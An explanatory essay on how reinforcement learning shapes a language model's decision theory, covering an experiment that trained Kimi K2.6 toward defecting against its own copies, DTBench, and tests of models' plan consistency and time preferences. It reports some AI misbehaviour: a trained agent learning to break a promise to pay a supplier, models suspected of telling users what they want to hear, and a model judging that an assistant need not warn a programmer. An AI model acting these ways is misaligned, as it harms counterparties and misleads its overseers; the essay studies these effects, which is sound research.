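Training sets the weights that determine whether Thursday's call follows Monday's note. The argument that a frozen model is updateless depends on training having picked the policy with the highest ex ante value. That becomes doubtful when another agent's behavior depends on the policy itself, which can happen even if the only other agent is a second copy of the same model.

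### The copy game

Suppose two calls run the same model on the same context, and each must cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. Each earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 points and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a call's own score by 1 point and raises the other call's score by 2.

If one call cooperates with probability *p* and its copy with probability *q*, the first call's expected payoff is

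*pq* × 1 + *p*(1 − *q*) × (−1) + (1 − *p*)*q* × 2 = 2*q* − *p*

With *q* held fixed, the payoff falls steadily as *p* rises, by one point from *p* = 0 (never cooperating) to *p* = 1 (always cooperating). But the two calls have the same weights and the same context, so *q* equals *p* and the payoff is *p*. The payoff then rises at the same rate, so always cooperating is the best policy.

A causal decision theorist uses the first slope, because her choice has no effect on the copy's. An updateless agent uses the second, because she is choosing the policy that both calls will follow. Evidential decision theory can go either way, as a footnote works out in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026 (RL is reinforcement learning). Under EDT, cooperating is evidence about one's own *p*, and therefore about the copy's. How strong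 the evidence is depends on how unsure the agent was about *p* beforehand. If her distribution over *p* has mean *m* and variance *v*, the copy's estimated chance of cooperating is higher by

*r* = *v* / (*m*(1 − *m*))

when she cooperates than when she defects. Cooperating costs her one point and raises what she expects from the copy by 2*r*, so EDT favors it only when *r* is above one half.

| What the agent believes about *p* | *r* | EDT's recommendation |
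|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | Cooperate |
| U-shaped (the Jeffreys prior) | 1/2 | Indifferent |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1/3 | Defect |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | Defect |

An agent that has run the same prompt on its own weights a thousand times knows *p* almost exactly. Under EDT it then defects, while under the updateless rule it still cooperates. Favoring EDT over CDT therefore differs from being updateless, even in a game where people often group the two together.

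### Which slope the training method follows

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers to a prompt, something scores them, and the training method changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. One such method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces each one by the difference between its score and the group's average. In the Kimi experiment, an answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other answers in its group.

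If twelve answers in a group of sixteen cooperate and four defect, each cooperator meets eleven other cooperators and four defectors, and averages 7/15, or about 0.47 points. Each defector meets twelve cooperators and three other defectors, and averages 1.6 points. The group average is 0.75, so the update makes cooperating less likely and defecting more likely. Defectors average 17/15 of a point more than cooperators whatever the mix, provided that the group contains both. The gap slightly exceeds one point because no answer plays against itself, so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does.

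Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability of cooperating through the logistic curve *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ), whose slope is *p*(1 − *p*). Raising θ increases the policy's expected payoff at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). In a large group, the average update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times a cooperator's score minus a defector's, and that difference is −1. The update therefore has the same size as the true gradient but the opposite sign, because the method leaves out the effect of θ on the 2*q* term in the payoff. Changing θ also changes the copy's behavior, but the method credits each answer only with that answer's own effect, given how the rest of the group behaved.

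Training on raw scores, without subtracting the group average, would still push the model towards defection, because defectors would outscore cooperators in expectation. The average update would be the same, but noisier. The subtraction does matter when all sixteen answers agree, because every score then equals the average and the weights don't move. A model that never defects would therefore get no push towards defection, but one that cooperates 99% of the time would get one fairly often, since about 15% of its groups would contain at least one defector.

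### The Kimi K2.6 experiment

The August 2026 experiment applied this procedure to Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI language model. Training ran for 70 steps, each with 16 sampled answers to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 35,840 answers. It changed only a small set of added weights. The experimenters chose prompts on which the model cooperated at different rates before this training, so that there would be some defection to reinforce.

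Every prompt described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. None contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" or "Newcomb", but Kimi still reliably recognized the game. In one prompt, two vendors at a fair each post a card that either keeps the standard price or slashes it. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and an automated program checks only whether it mentions a river, which counts as cooperating.

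The experimenters printed one answer to the vendor prompt from each of three stages of training. At step 1, Kimi first argues that slashing the price dominates, then reasons at length that an identical model will reach the same conclusion it does, and holds its price. At step 35, it holds again on similar grounds. At step 70, by which point training had converged on defection, it notes that the other vendor is the same model but concludes from this that both will see that slashing dominates, and it slashes.

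The average reward in the game fell during training, and one reader of the note took this as a sign that the algorithm had gone catastrophically wrong. The reply was that standard methods improve a policy while holding the other copies fixed, and that training succeeded by that measure. With the payoffs given above, a model that always defects earns twice as much against the original Kimi as the original earns against itself. After training, though, it plays against its own copy and earns nothing.

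Some of the prompts offered 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. With this payoff, full cooperation is no longer the ex ante optimal policy. Two copies that each cooperate with probability *p* expect 9*p* − 8*p*² points each, which peaks at about 2.53 when *p* is 9/16, compared with 1 point for always cooperating. They do best by randomizing, so that one sometimes defects while the other cooperates. Training still pushed towards defection, and did so more strongly, because a defector's expected lead over a cooperator grows to 1 + 8*q*, where *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates.

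These results are expected given how the algorithm assigns credit. More interestingly, the training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues had asked in 2024 whether training a model in a Newcomb-like environment would make it broadly inclined towards CDT, even on abstract questions. The experimenters asked Kimi an open question about its overall favorite decision theory 1,000 times, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before.

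They also tested Kimi on 130 multiple-choice questions from DTBench, a benchmark described below, whose answers can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the EDT-only answers. The change spread beyond the game Kimi had practiced, since only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too), and 3 were abstract.

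*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* states several of the result's limits. The experimenters designed the experiment to produce the effect as cheaply as possible, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a product on environments that mirror the copy game so directly. In more general settings with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though the total amount of training may be far larger. Deliberate training towards some other theory might easily override it. The experimenters have no good estimate of the effect's size in production.

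The p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁸ for the open question rules out chance in the sampling of answers, but it doesn't measure how much the outcome would vary between training runs. An earlier run gave broadly similar results, but the experimenters changed the environments during it. They also sampled only one answer per question for each benchmark result. When they resampled one question about a thousand times before and after training, the share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%, a smaller proportional increase than for the open question.

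### Ratifiable policies and learners that never settle

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues developed the general theory behind the copy game five years earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They studied decision problems in which the rewards and the next state may depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the act it takes. In their motivating example, a self-driving car picks at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which. Careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks better. But if such cars always drive carefully, people learn to cut in front of them, and the trips get much longer. The daily experiment missed this effect because people's expectations stayed fixed while the car varied its style.

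The paper studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each act in each state, update these estimates from experience, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's policy converges, it must converge to a *ratifiable* policy. A policy π is ratifiable if every act it takes with positive probability has the highest expected value among the available acts, given that π is the policy. In symbols, π(*a* | *s*) > 0 only if *a* maximises *q*_π(*a* | *s*), where *q*_π is the expected reward from taking act *a* in state *s* while the environment responds to π. The theorem requires that the estimates become accurate in the limit and that the learner eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimate.

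If a settled policy took an act that was worse than another, given that policy, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the learner would change its policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box is worth 10*p* and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5, where *p* is the policy's probability of taking one box. Taking both is better by 5 for every *p*, so it is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, while always taking one box earns 10. When both players in a symmetric game follow the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing alone. The copy game is a prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so a value-based learner that meets the theorem's conditions either converges to defection, which earns both copies nothing, or doesn't converge.

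Ratifiable and optimal policies sometimes coincide. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who has predicted your policy, waits in the city where he expects you to be. If survival is worth 10, choosing each city with probability one half has an expected value of 5. This is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one, but epsilon-greedy learners, a common type, can't reach it. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimated value, except for a small chance of exploring that shrinks over time. While its estimate for Damascus is higher, Death waits in Damascus, so that estimate falls until Aleppo looks better, and then the same happens in Aleppo. The learner can end up spending half its days in each city and still survive hardly any of them, because on any given day its policy picks one city with near certainty and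 Death waits there.

A softmax learner, which mixes its acts in proportions that depend on their estimated values, can do better. In experiments on a lopsided version of the problem, it reliably found the right mixture if its randomness declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues proved that a softmax learner almost surely never converges in the Repellor Problem, a three-act problem they constructed. The only ratifiable policy there is an even mixture, and a learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They suspect but have not proved that the learner also fails to converge in rock-paper-scissors against a copy when a loss subtracts ten times what a win adds. In their runs of that game, the learner kept swinging between moves.

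If a language model's policy cycled like this, the fixed policy released to users would depend partly on when the developer stopped training.

It is less clear how far the theorem applies to language models. Methods like GRPO adjust the probabilities of answers directly instead of choosing acts from a table of estimated values, and Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods for later work. But the copy-game calculation gives a direct reason to expect these methods to settle at the same point. Readers of the Kimi note worked through a similar case for Newcomb's problem, with a reward of 10*p* − *x*, where *p* is the policy's probability of taking one box and *x* is 1 if the sampled answer takes one box and 0 if it takes both. Within a group, *p* is the same for every answer, so one-box answers always score lower and the update reduces *p*. The policy's average reward is 9*p*, so it falls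 as training proceeds.

What training selects also depends on exploration. Without a guarantee that the learner keeps trying every act, Bell and colleagues could prove only that the acts it keeps taking all have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, including one that always takes one box. The unanimous group in GRPO is a similar case. If earlier training has made a model nearly certain to cooperate with copies, the model may rarely defect during later training, even though that training would reinforce defection.

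The same thing can happen in the pump sale when the supplier ships only after a successful trial run. Suppose the factory trains its agent on Thursday's contexts and scores each answer by the money left in the account. The pump has already been delivered in every one of these contexts, so an answer that pays scores 1,000 dollars lower than one that doesn't. The model would learn to break its promise to pay, even though every score is accurate. As it learns to refuse, the trial runs fail and suppliers stop shipping, but no single answer gets a lower score for that.

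### Training that credits the whole policy

Other scoring rules can make training favor cooperation instead. Suppose each answer in the copy game receives the pair's combined points, which are 2 when both cooperate, 1 when one does, and 0 when neither does. Cooperating therefore adds one point to an answer's score, whatever its copy does. The Kimi experimenters think AI companies probably already use such shared rewards when they train models to work in teams of subagents. A model trained this way needn't have learned anything about its correlation with copies, since a causal decision theorist would also cooperate if she received the pair's total.

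Scoring whole sets of weights is closer to what the updateless rule requires. In evolution strategies, a method that predates current language models, the trainer makes many slightly altered versions of the weights, scores each one, and moves towards those that did well. If each version plays the copy game against itself, a version that cooperates with probability *p* scores *p* on average, so the more cooperative versions win. One reader of the note argued that this would also teach a model to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the trainer can run each version to find out how often it pays and leave the ones that refuse stranded in the desert. Another reader predicted that training on ordinary samples would have the opposite effect. Both readers argued from how the algorithms work, and neither reported a training run. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work with the same general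 result, in which learners that assign values to policies instead of acts converge on the best policy they considered.

What training selects can also depend on the human or model that scores the answers. Oesterheld (2019) models a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to maximize the score an overseer gives each act. If the overseer sees only that the agent took one box, and scores the act by what the box probably held given that choice, she will reward taking one box. If she looks inside before scoring, she will reward taking both, because that always adds a little. In the pump case, a rater who simply approves of paying bills would likewise reward payment on Thursday, without considering what suppliers predict.

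Selection also happens after training, when a company compares candidate models and releases one. A reader of the Kimi note compared this to evolution in separate populations. Defectors may take over within each population, but populations with more cooperators do better on average and spread. Companies have good commercial reasons to want copies of their models to work well together, so this selection could be strong. It only corrects the problem if the tests let other agents respond to the candidate's policy. There is no evidence on whether selection during training or selection between candidates is stronger in practice.

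When outcomes depend on the policy, training can therefore select the ex ante optimal policy only if it scores policies, or scores individual acts in a way that happens to favor the same policy.

### What models say they endorse

Asking models about decision problems might show whether training has made them updateless. DTBench, the benchmark used in the Kimi experiment, comes from a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes the scores, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are capability questions with objectively correct answers, about cases such as interactions with copies of the agent or with someone who predicts it. Random guessing would score 40%. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.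 They have no official right answers and don't count towards the score.

The best models answer almost all of the capability questions correctly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Kimi K2.6 still got just under 90% after it was trained to defect. Evidently, a model can know what each theory recommends and hold either attitude.

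Stronger models have so far tended to favor CDT less. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol their open question, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100, although Fable often added that it preferred the broader family of theories associated with LessWrong. When Kimi didn't choose CDT, it also usually chose functional or updateless decision theory rather than EDT.

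This trend is hard to reconcile with the simple view that reinforcement learning makes every model a causal decision theorist. A researcher who helped develop DTBench takes it as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training. That's plausible, but shared rewards would also explain the trend, and so would the large amount of writing in favor of these theories in the training data. We can't distinguish between these explanations using models' stated preferences.

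Models' stated views are also weak evidence about what they will do. A skeptical reader of the Kimi note suspects that models give answers they expect the user to like, since functional decision theory is a niche subject and people who bring it up tend to favor it. Kimi's answers shift with the framing. When asked whether cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin is irrational, the trained model said yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it said yes in none of 20.

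By the end of training, Kimi had converged on defecting in the copy game. Yet it still chose CDT only about a quarter of the time on the resampled question, which mentions that LessWrong users mostly take one box and asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Anyone using those answers to predict its play would usually have been wrong.

Some attitude questions measure more than a model's preference between CDT and EDT. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, gives an example in which an assistant notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more like a causal than an evidential decision theorist. The question asks whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT might easily say the same. Sixteen of the answers in which Opus 4.7 departed at least partly from EDT were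 to questions with this kind of confound.

### Testing for updatelessness

DTBench mostly doesn't test the distinction between updateful and updateless choice, which is the important one for an agent that must keep a promise after the benefit has arrived. Its attitude score sorts answers by whether they agree with EDT or CDT. Cooper went through the 17 unconfounded questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. In 13 of them, updateful EDT, updateless EDT and functional decision theory all give the same answer. Updateful EDT differs from the other two in only 2.

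DTBench's developers want to add updatelessness as a dimension and have invited others to write an extension, but they say it is "not currently a priority". A high EDT score on the benchmark would therefore not show whether a model in Parfit's hitchhiker pays the driver once it is safely in the city. Model developers do pay some attention to decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an evaluation of it among the alignment tests.

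Parfit's hitchhiker would make a natural behavioral test, because the tester can play the driver and measure how often the model pays. She can run the model many times on the context in which it has already reached the city, count how often it pays, and offer rides at that rate. A model that reasons updatelessly should pay even when its context states that the rescue is over and that nobody will reward the payment. But a model might also pay out of honesty or gratitude, or because its training rewarded paying debts. To separate these motives from updateless reasoning, the tester could vary whether the driver's decision depends on the model's policy while keeping the promise and the debt the same.

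## How reading new context can reverse an earlier plan

The context for Thursday's call contains a delivery notice that Monday's did not, and this notice can change the model's answer even though its weights are the same. Sometimes the answer should change. If the notice mentions a cracked housing, for example, the factory would want its agent to withhold the payment. To judge an agent that has dropped a plan, we need to know whether its answer changed because the new text contained relevant information or for some other reason.

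### Updating without changing the weights

A language model can pick up a pattern from its context alone. After reading ten lines that each pair a part number with a warehouse, it can often predict the warehouse for an eleventh part. This ability is called *in-context learning*, and a common explanation treats it as approximate Bayesian inference. On this account, training has taught the network about many processes θ that might produce a text, and how common each one is. Reading a context *c* makes some of them more probable, and the prediction for an output *y* averages over them:

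P(*y* | *c*) = Σ P(θ | *c*) × P(*y* | θ, *c*)

If the training texts come from such a mixture, the best possible predictor gives exactly these probabilities. The network doesn't need to compute the terms separately, as long as its predictions are close to their sum.

One test of this account relies on the fact that a Bayesian can't expect her own beliefs to drift in a particular direction. In the earlier inspection example, the buyer starts by giving the pump an 80% chance of working. A good report, which arrives 74% of the time, raises this to 97.3%, and a bad one lowers it to 30.8%. The weighted average is still 80%, a property that makes her estimate a martingale. If a model instead lowers its estimate only to 70% after a bad report, the average rises to 90%, and the model accepts a pump that it should send back.

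Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this kind of test to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated coin tosses. They found violations of the martingale property in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also did not respond to additional data as Bayesian learning requires, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. These results rule out exact Bayesian updating, but the size of the errors, and whether they are large enough to change an act, depends on the model and the task.

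Language models can make very large errors when they update their beliefs in poker. In 2026, Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 statements of belief from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player games. They compared these with two calculated answers, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the answer based on the cards alone. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its revisions were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones. An agent that updates like this may abandon a plan over trivial news and keep it after decisive news. However, Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models update.

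### Four causes of a reversed plan

Suppose the agent plans on Monday to pay on delivery but doesn't pay on Thursday. One possible cause is relevant news, such as a cracked housing on the delivered item. In that case, the agent hasn't broken its plan.

Another is a *faulty update*. The notice reports that the pump passed inspection, as expected in Monday's plan, but the model wrongly concludes that the pump is probably defective. A third is a *shift in values*. The model draws the right conclusion about the pump, but the notice comes with a reminder about the quarterly budget, and the model now gives more weight to keeping cash than it did when it planned. The last is *sampling noise*. A model that pays with probability 0.9 on both days will fail to pay one time in ten without having changed its assessment of anything.

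Only the faulty update and the shift in values are dynamic inconsistency in the model's judgement, because in both cases the model assesses a foreseen situation differently once it arrives. The supplier also loses 1,000 dollars when sampling noise causes the reversal, but the remedy is different. Sampling at a lower temperature (a setting that makes the most probable output even more likely) can reduce noise but can't correct a mistaken assessment.

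Shifts in a model's values are easy to produce. The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using 28 pairs of gambles. The models often chose the safer gamble, which had a modest payoff, but priced the riskier one higher when asked to value both in a separate session. This reversal persisted at their highest reasoning settings. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. A purchasing agent could therefore choose a safe contract over a risky one on Monday, then on Thursday be willing to sell the safe one for less than it would ask for the risky one, even though neither contract had changed.

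Social framing has a similar effect. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple allocation games. Most models favored equal splits, and their aversion to inequality was stronger than people's in similar experiments. When the researchers masked the social context, the models' choices moved toward maximizing payoffs. An agent may likewise treat a promise to pay a named supplier differently from an "outstanding liability" of the same amount.

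### Comparing plans with acts

A test of dynamic consistency can give the model the same news in both conditions. In the first, the tester describes a possible event and asks the model what it should do if that event occurs, such as "If the pump arrives and passes inspection, will you pay?" In the second, she gives the model a context in which the pump has arrived and passed inspection, with no further information. She runs each condition many times and compares the two distributions of choices.

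Suppose the model plans to pay in 90% of the runs and actually pays in 60%. Its probability of paying has shifted by 30 points. But if the tester pairs plans and acts at random, they disagree 42% of the time, since

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

The disagreement rate reflects both the shift and random variation. A model that pays 90% of the time on both occasions disagrees in 18% of pairs. A model that pays half the time on both occasions disagrees in 50%, more often than the model whose judgement shifted, although its own judgement didn't shift. If the later call can see the plan, the two draws are no longer independent. The same 90% and 60% can then produce any disagreement rate between 30% and 50%, depending on which runs depart from their plans.

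The standard error of the difference is about 6 points with 100 runs of each kind, so a 30-point shift would be clear. With 20 runs of each, the standard error is about 13 points, and a 15-point shift would be hard to distinguish from chance.

As controls, the tester should reword the planning question to see how much the answer changes with wording alone, and run the later call with and without the earlier plan in its context to see how much the plan affects the later answer. She should also ask separately what the model *should* do and what it *will* do. A sophisticated chooser that foresees its own refusal would predict it, so asking only for a prediction would hide the gap between what the model thinks it should do and what it will do.

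A tester can tell a faulty update from a shift in values by also asking the model for probabilities. On Monday, she asks how likely the pump would be to work if it passed inspection, and on Thursday she asks how likely it is to work now that it has passed. If the two probabilities agree but the acts differ, the problem is in how the model gets from beliefs to acts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* suggests that such cases occur, since some of its agents' failures in text-based grid worlds came from how they used information they already had. When the researchers in that study inserted the opening of one decision's reasoning into another and forced the model to act, the act followed the inserted reasoning. A tester who leaves Monday's full reasoning in Thursday's context may therefore find high consistency because the model is continuing that reasoning.

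None of the experiments that follow runs this whole test, but several cover parts of it.

### Showing a model its earlier answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how much seeing its first answer affects a model's second. The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again after giving it advice from a fictitious second model. The second prompt either displayed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank, and the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

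Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, Gemma received no new information, so any change came from sampling or small differences in wording. The reported averages imply that this baseline rate of noise was about 12%. When Gemma could see its first answer and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new evidence about the city.

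Gemma didn't simply copy the displayed answer. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, it rejected a wrong answer displayed as its own in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the experimenters displayed its real answer. Whether Gemma took the answer to be its own mattered more. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

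Opposing advice had a much larger effect than it should have. If a Bayesian has confidence *p* in one of two answers and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other, her confidence should fall to

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

so she should switch only if *p* is below *a*. An adviser who is right half the time gives her no information. Yet Gemma, when it couldn't see its first answer, switched more often than not on such advice if its confidence had been below 0.77. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, the threshold was 0.96. A Bayesian who starts at 0.80 would drop to 0.63 on hearing from that adviser and keep her answer, whereas Gemma usually changed it. Its revisions after opposing advice were on average 2.6 times too large, while those after supporting advice were only about 10% too large.

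Sticking to a visible answer for no good reason is a fault when estimating latitudes, but it is close to what resolute choice requires of an agent that has made a promise, and it takes no effort to arrange. The experiment suggests that a later call is more likely to keep to a stored plan if the note reads as the model's own decision than if it reads as a message from "the planning agent". Even with its first answer in view, though, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time after opposing advice (85.0% when the answer was hidden), so a plausible message from a third party could undo many plans. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same tendency to keep visible answers. All of these models are now old, and the effect has not yet been shown to extend from facts to promises.

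### Flip rates when decisions come back as context

Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave models eight everyday dilemmas for students, written in Korean, with no objectively correct answers. Each model first sorted the information into facts, inferences and emotional signals and chose an action. Lee and Park then inserted that output into the context of a second turn and recorded how often the chosen action changed. Across 19 older models, this flip rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.85.

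The second turn repeated the same problem instead of presenting a contingency planned for in the first, so the range of flip rates doesn't measure how often models broke their plans. The range also covers only the condition with feedback, so it can't show whether seeing its earlier decision made a given model more or less likely to flip. Sampling noise probably explains little of the range, because models chose the same action almost every time when the experimenters kept the earlier state fixed and repeated the second turn. A model with a flip rate of 0.85 must then have switched fairly systematically from one action to another. Lee and Park suggest that some models treat a returned decision as a draft to improve, perhaps because training rewarded improved answers.

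Across the 12 newer models with results for both conditions, the average flip rate was 0.385 without the earlier output and 0.069 with it, and six of the models never flipped when they had it. This fits the finding that models are more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. However, the same 12 models had a flip rate of only 0.080 when they answered in free form, without the sorting step. The protocols differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the improvement may have come from offsetting instability that the sorting format introduced.

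Lee and Park also excluded a thirteenth model, GPT-4.1 mini, from the main analysis. OpenAI had announced its retirement just before data collection, and it was the only newer model whose flip rate rose with feedback, from 0.231 to 0.281. They disclose that this anomaly was one reason they excluded it. They also disclose that one of them has applied for patents on parts of the method.

A control experiment in the same paper, at least as relevant to framing, replaced facts, inferences and emotions with unrelated form fields. The 12 models flipped at a rate of 0.082 with fields for color, animal, weather, food and mood, and at a rate of 0.419 with fields for time, place, participant, activity and object. Someone designing a note-taking template for agents might well choose the second set, since it looks like sensible record-keeping.

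### Present bias

Strotz's consumer reverses her plan because a reward has come closer. Economists often describe her with two numbers. Her utility is

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

where *u*₀ is today's satisfaction, δ is a constant yearly discount factor and β is an extra weight on everything that isn't immediate. If β is 1, she is consistent. If β is below 1, she has *present bias*, which can produce the reversal that Strotz described.

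Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, estimated both numbers for seven models, including GPT-4.5, o1 and DeepSeek R1, using questions from a survey of 53 countries. Suppose a respondent regards 100 dollars today as equal to *X* dollars in one year and *Y* dollars in ten. Then δ = (*X*/*Y*)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δ*X*). Putting their median answers into these formulas gives a rough picture:

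| Median answers | *X* | *Y* | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and models together | 200 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| The seven models alone | 105 | 259 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

The models look more patient than people and show no present bias. Erdem and Ashok report that four of them had a δ above 1, meaning that they valued later money more than earlier money. But the median answers in their table imply a δ below 1 for every model, since none was above 110 dollars after one year or below 150 after ten. The typical answers instead put β slightly above 1. This would also make a model's choices inconsistent over time, but in the opposite direction from present bias, since an agent with β above 1 may plan to take the early reward and then decide to wait.

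In other tests, models' patience varied with the model and the prompt. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 ranked options by how soon they paid and considered the amounts only when the timing was the same. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that small Qwen3 models had discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. It uses the hyperbolic formula, in which a reward *t* days away has the weight 1/(1 + *kt*). At the human rate of *k* = 0.013, 100 dollars in thirty days is worth 72 dollars now, and at *k* = 0.003 it is worth 92. Written reasoning increased present bias in the 4-billion-parameter model but made the 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

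Even a very patient agent that discounts hyperbolically can reverse a plan when two rewards are close enough in value. Strotz's proof of consistency requires a constant discount rate, but the hyperbolic rate varies with delay for any positive *k*.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect deadlines. Their 960 prompts offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt asked for results within one to five years, the 4-billion-parameter model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose coherently in 95–100% of cases, although the smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A small model's failure to respect deadlines is therefore poor evidence about how a frontier model will behave.

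*EconEvals* (2025) separates noise from preference more carefully. It offers each model $100 now or a larger sum after one of four delays, and asks each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions. It estimates an interest rate only for models whose choices are consistent enough to imply one.

These studies all infer the models' time preferences from choices offered at a single date. A direct test is easy to run because, for a language model, "today" is only a word or a date in the context. The tester can state that it is day zero and ask the model to choose between a reward on day ten and a larger one on day eleven. She can then state in a new call that it is day ten and the smaller reward is available now.

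### Models that expect themselves to choose badly

A model can also plan badly because it is wrong about its own later choices. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen to a model that has learned to predict other agents. In its example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and starting with a diamond but choosing a heart later always loses.

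Suppose a model has learned from players who choose their moves at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of their games and those who start with a heart win half, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. When a user asks the model to play like a winner, it starts with a diamond only a third of the time. Once it has played a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did. The model usually avoids the best opening because players who chose it usually went on to make mistakes, even though the model would not make them.

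Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model's predictions about the players in its training data are perfectly accurate, so more data of the same kind won't help. A sophisticated chooser also plans around what her later self will do, but she forecasts it correctly. A buyer's agent that had learned from the records of careless firms might turn down a good contract with four staged payments because the firms in those records that signed such contracts tended to miss a payment, even if the agent would make all four.

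Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects the forecast. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to play like a winner | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

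Douglas and colleagues proved that for finite tasks that end in a win or a loss, this process converges to an optimal policy as long as the original policy gave every action some chance. They then tested it on tic-tac-toe. They trained a network with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, had it play to win against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on its own games. Its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. But the measured incoherence, which compares the model's moves when asked to win with its unprompted moves, fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. The experiment therefore showed better play, but not that the model's predictions about itself had become more accurate.

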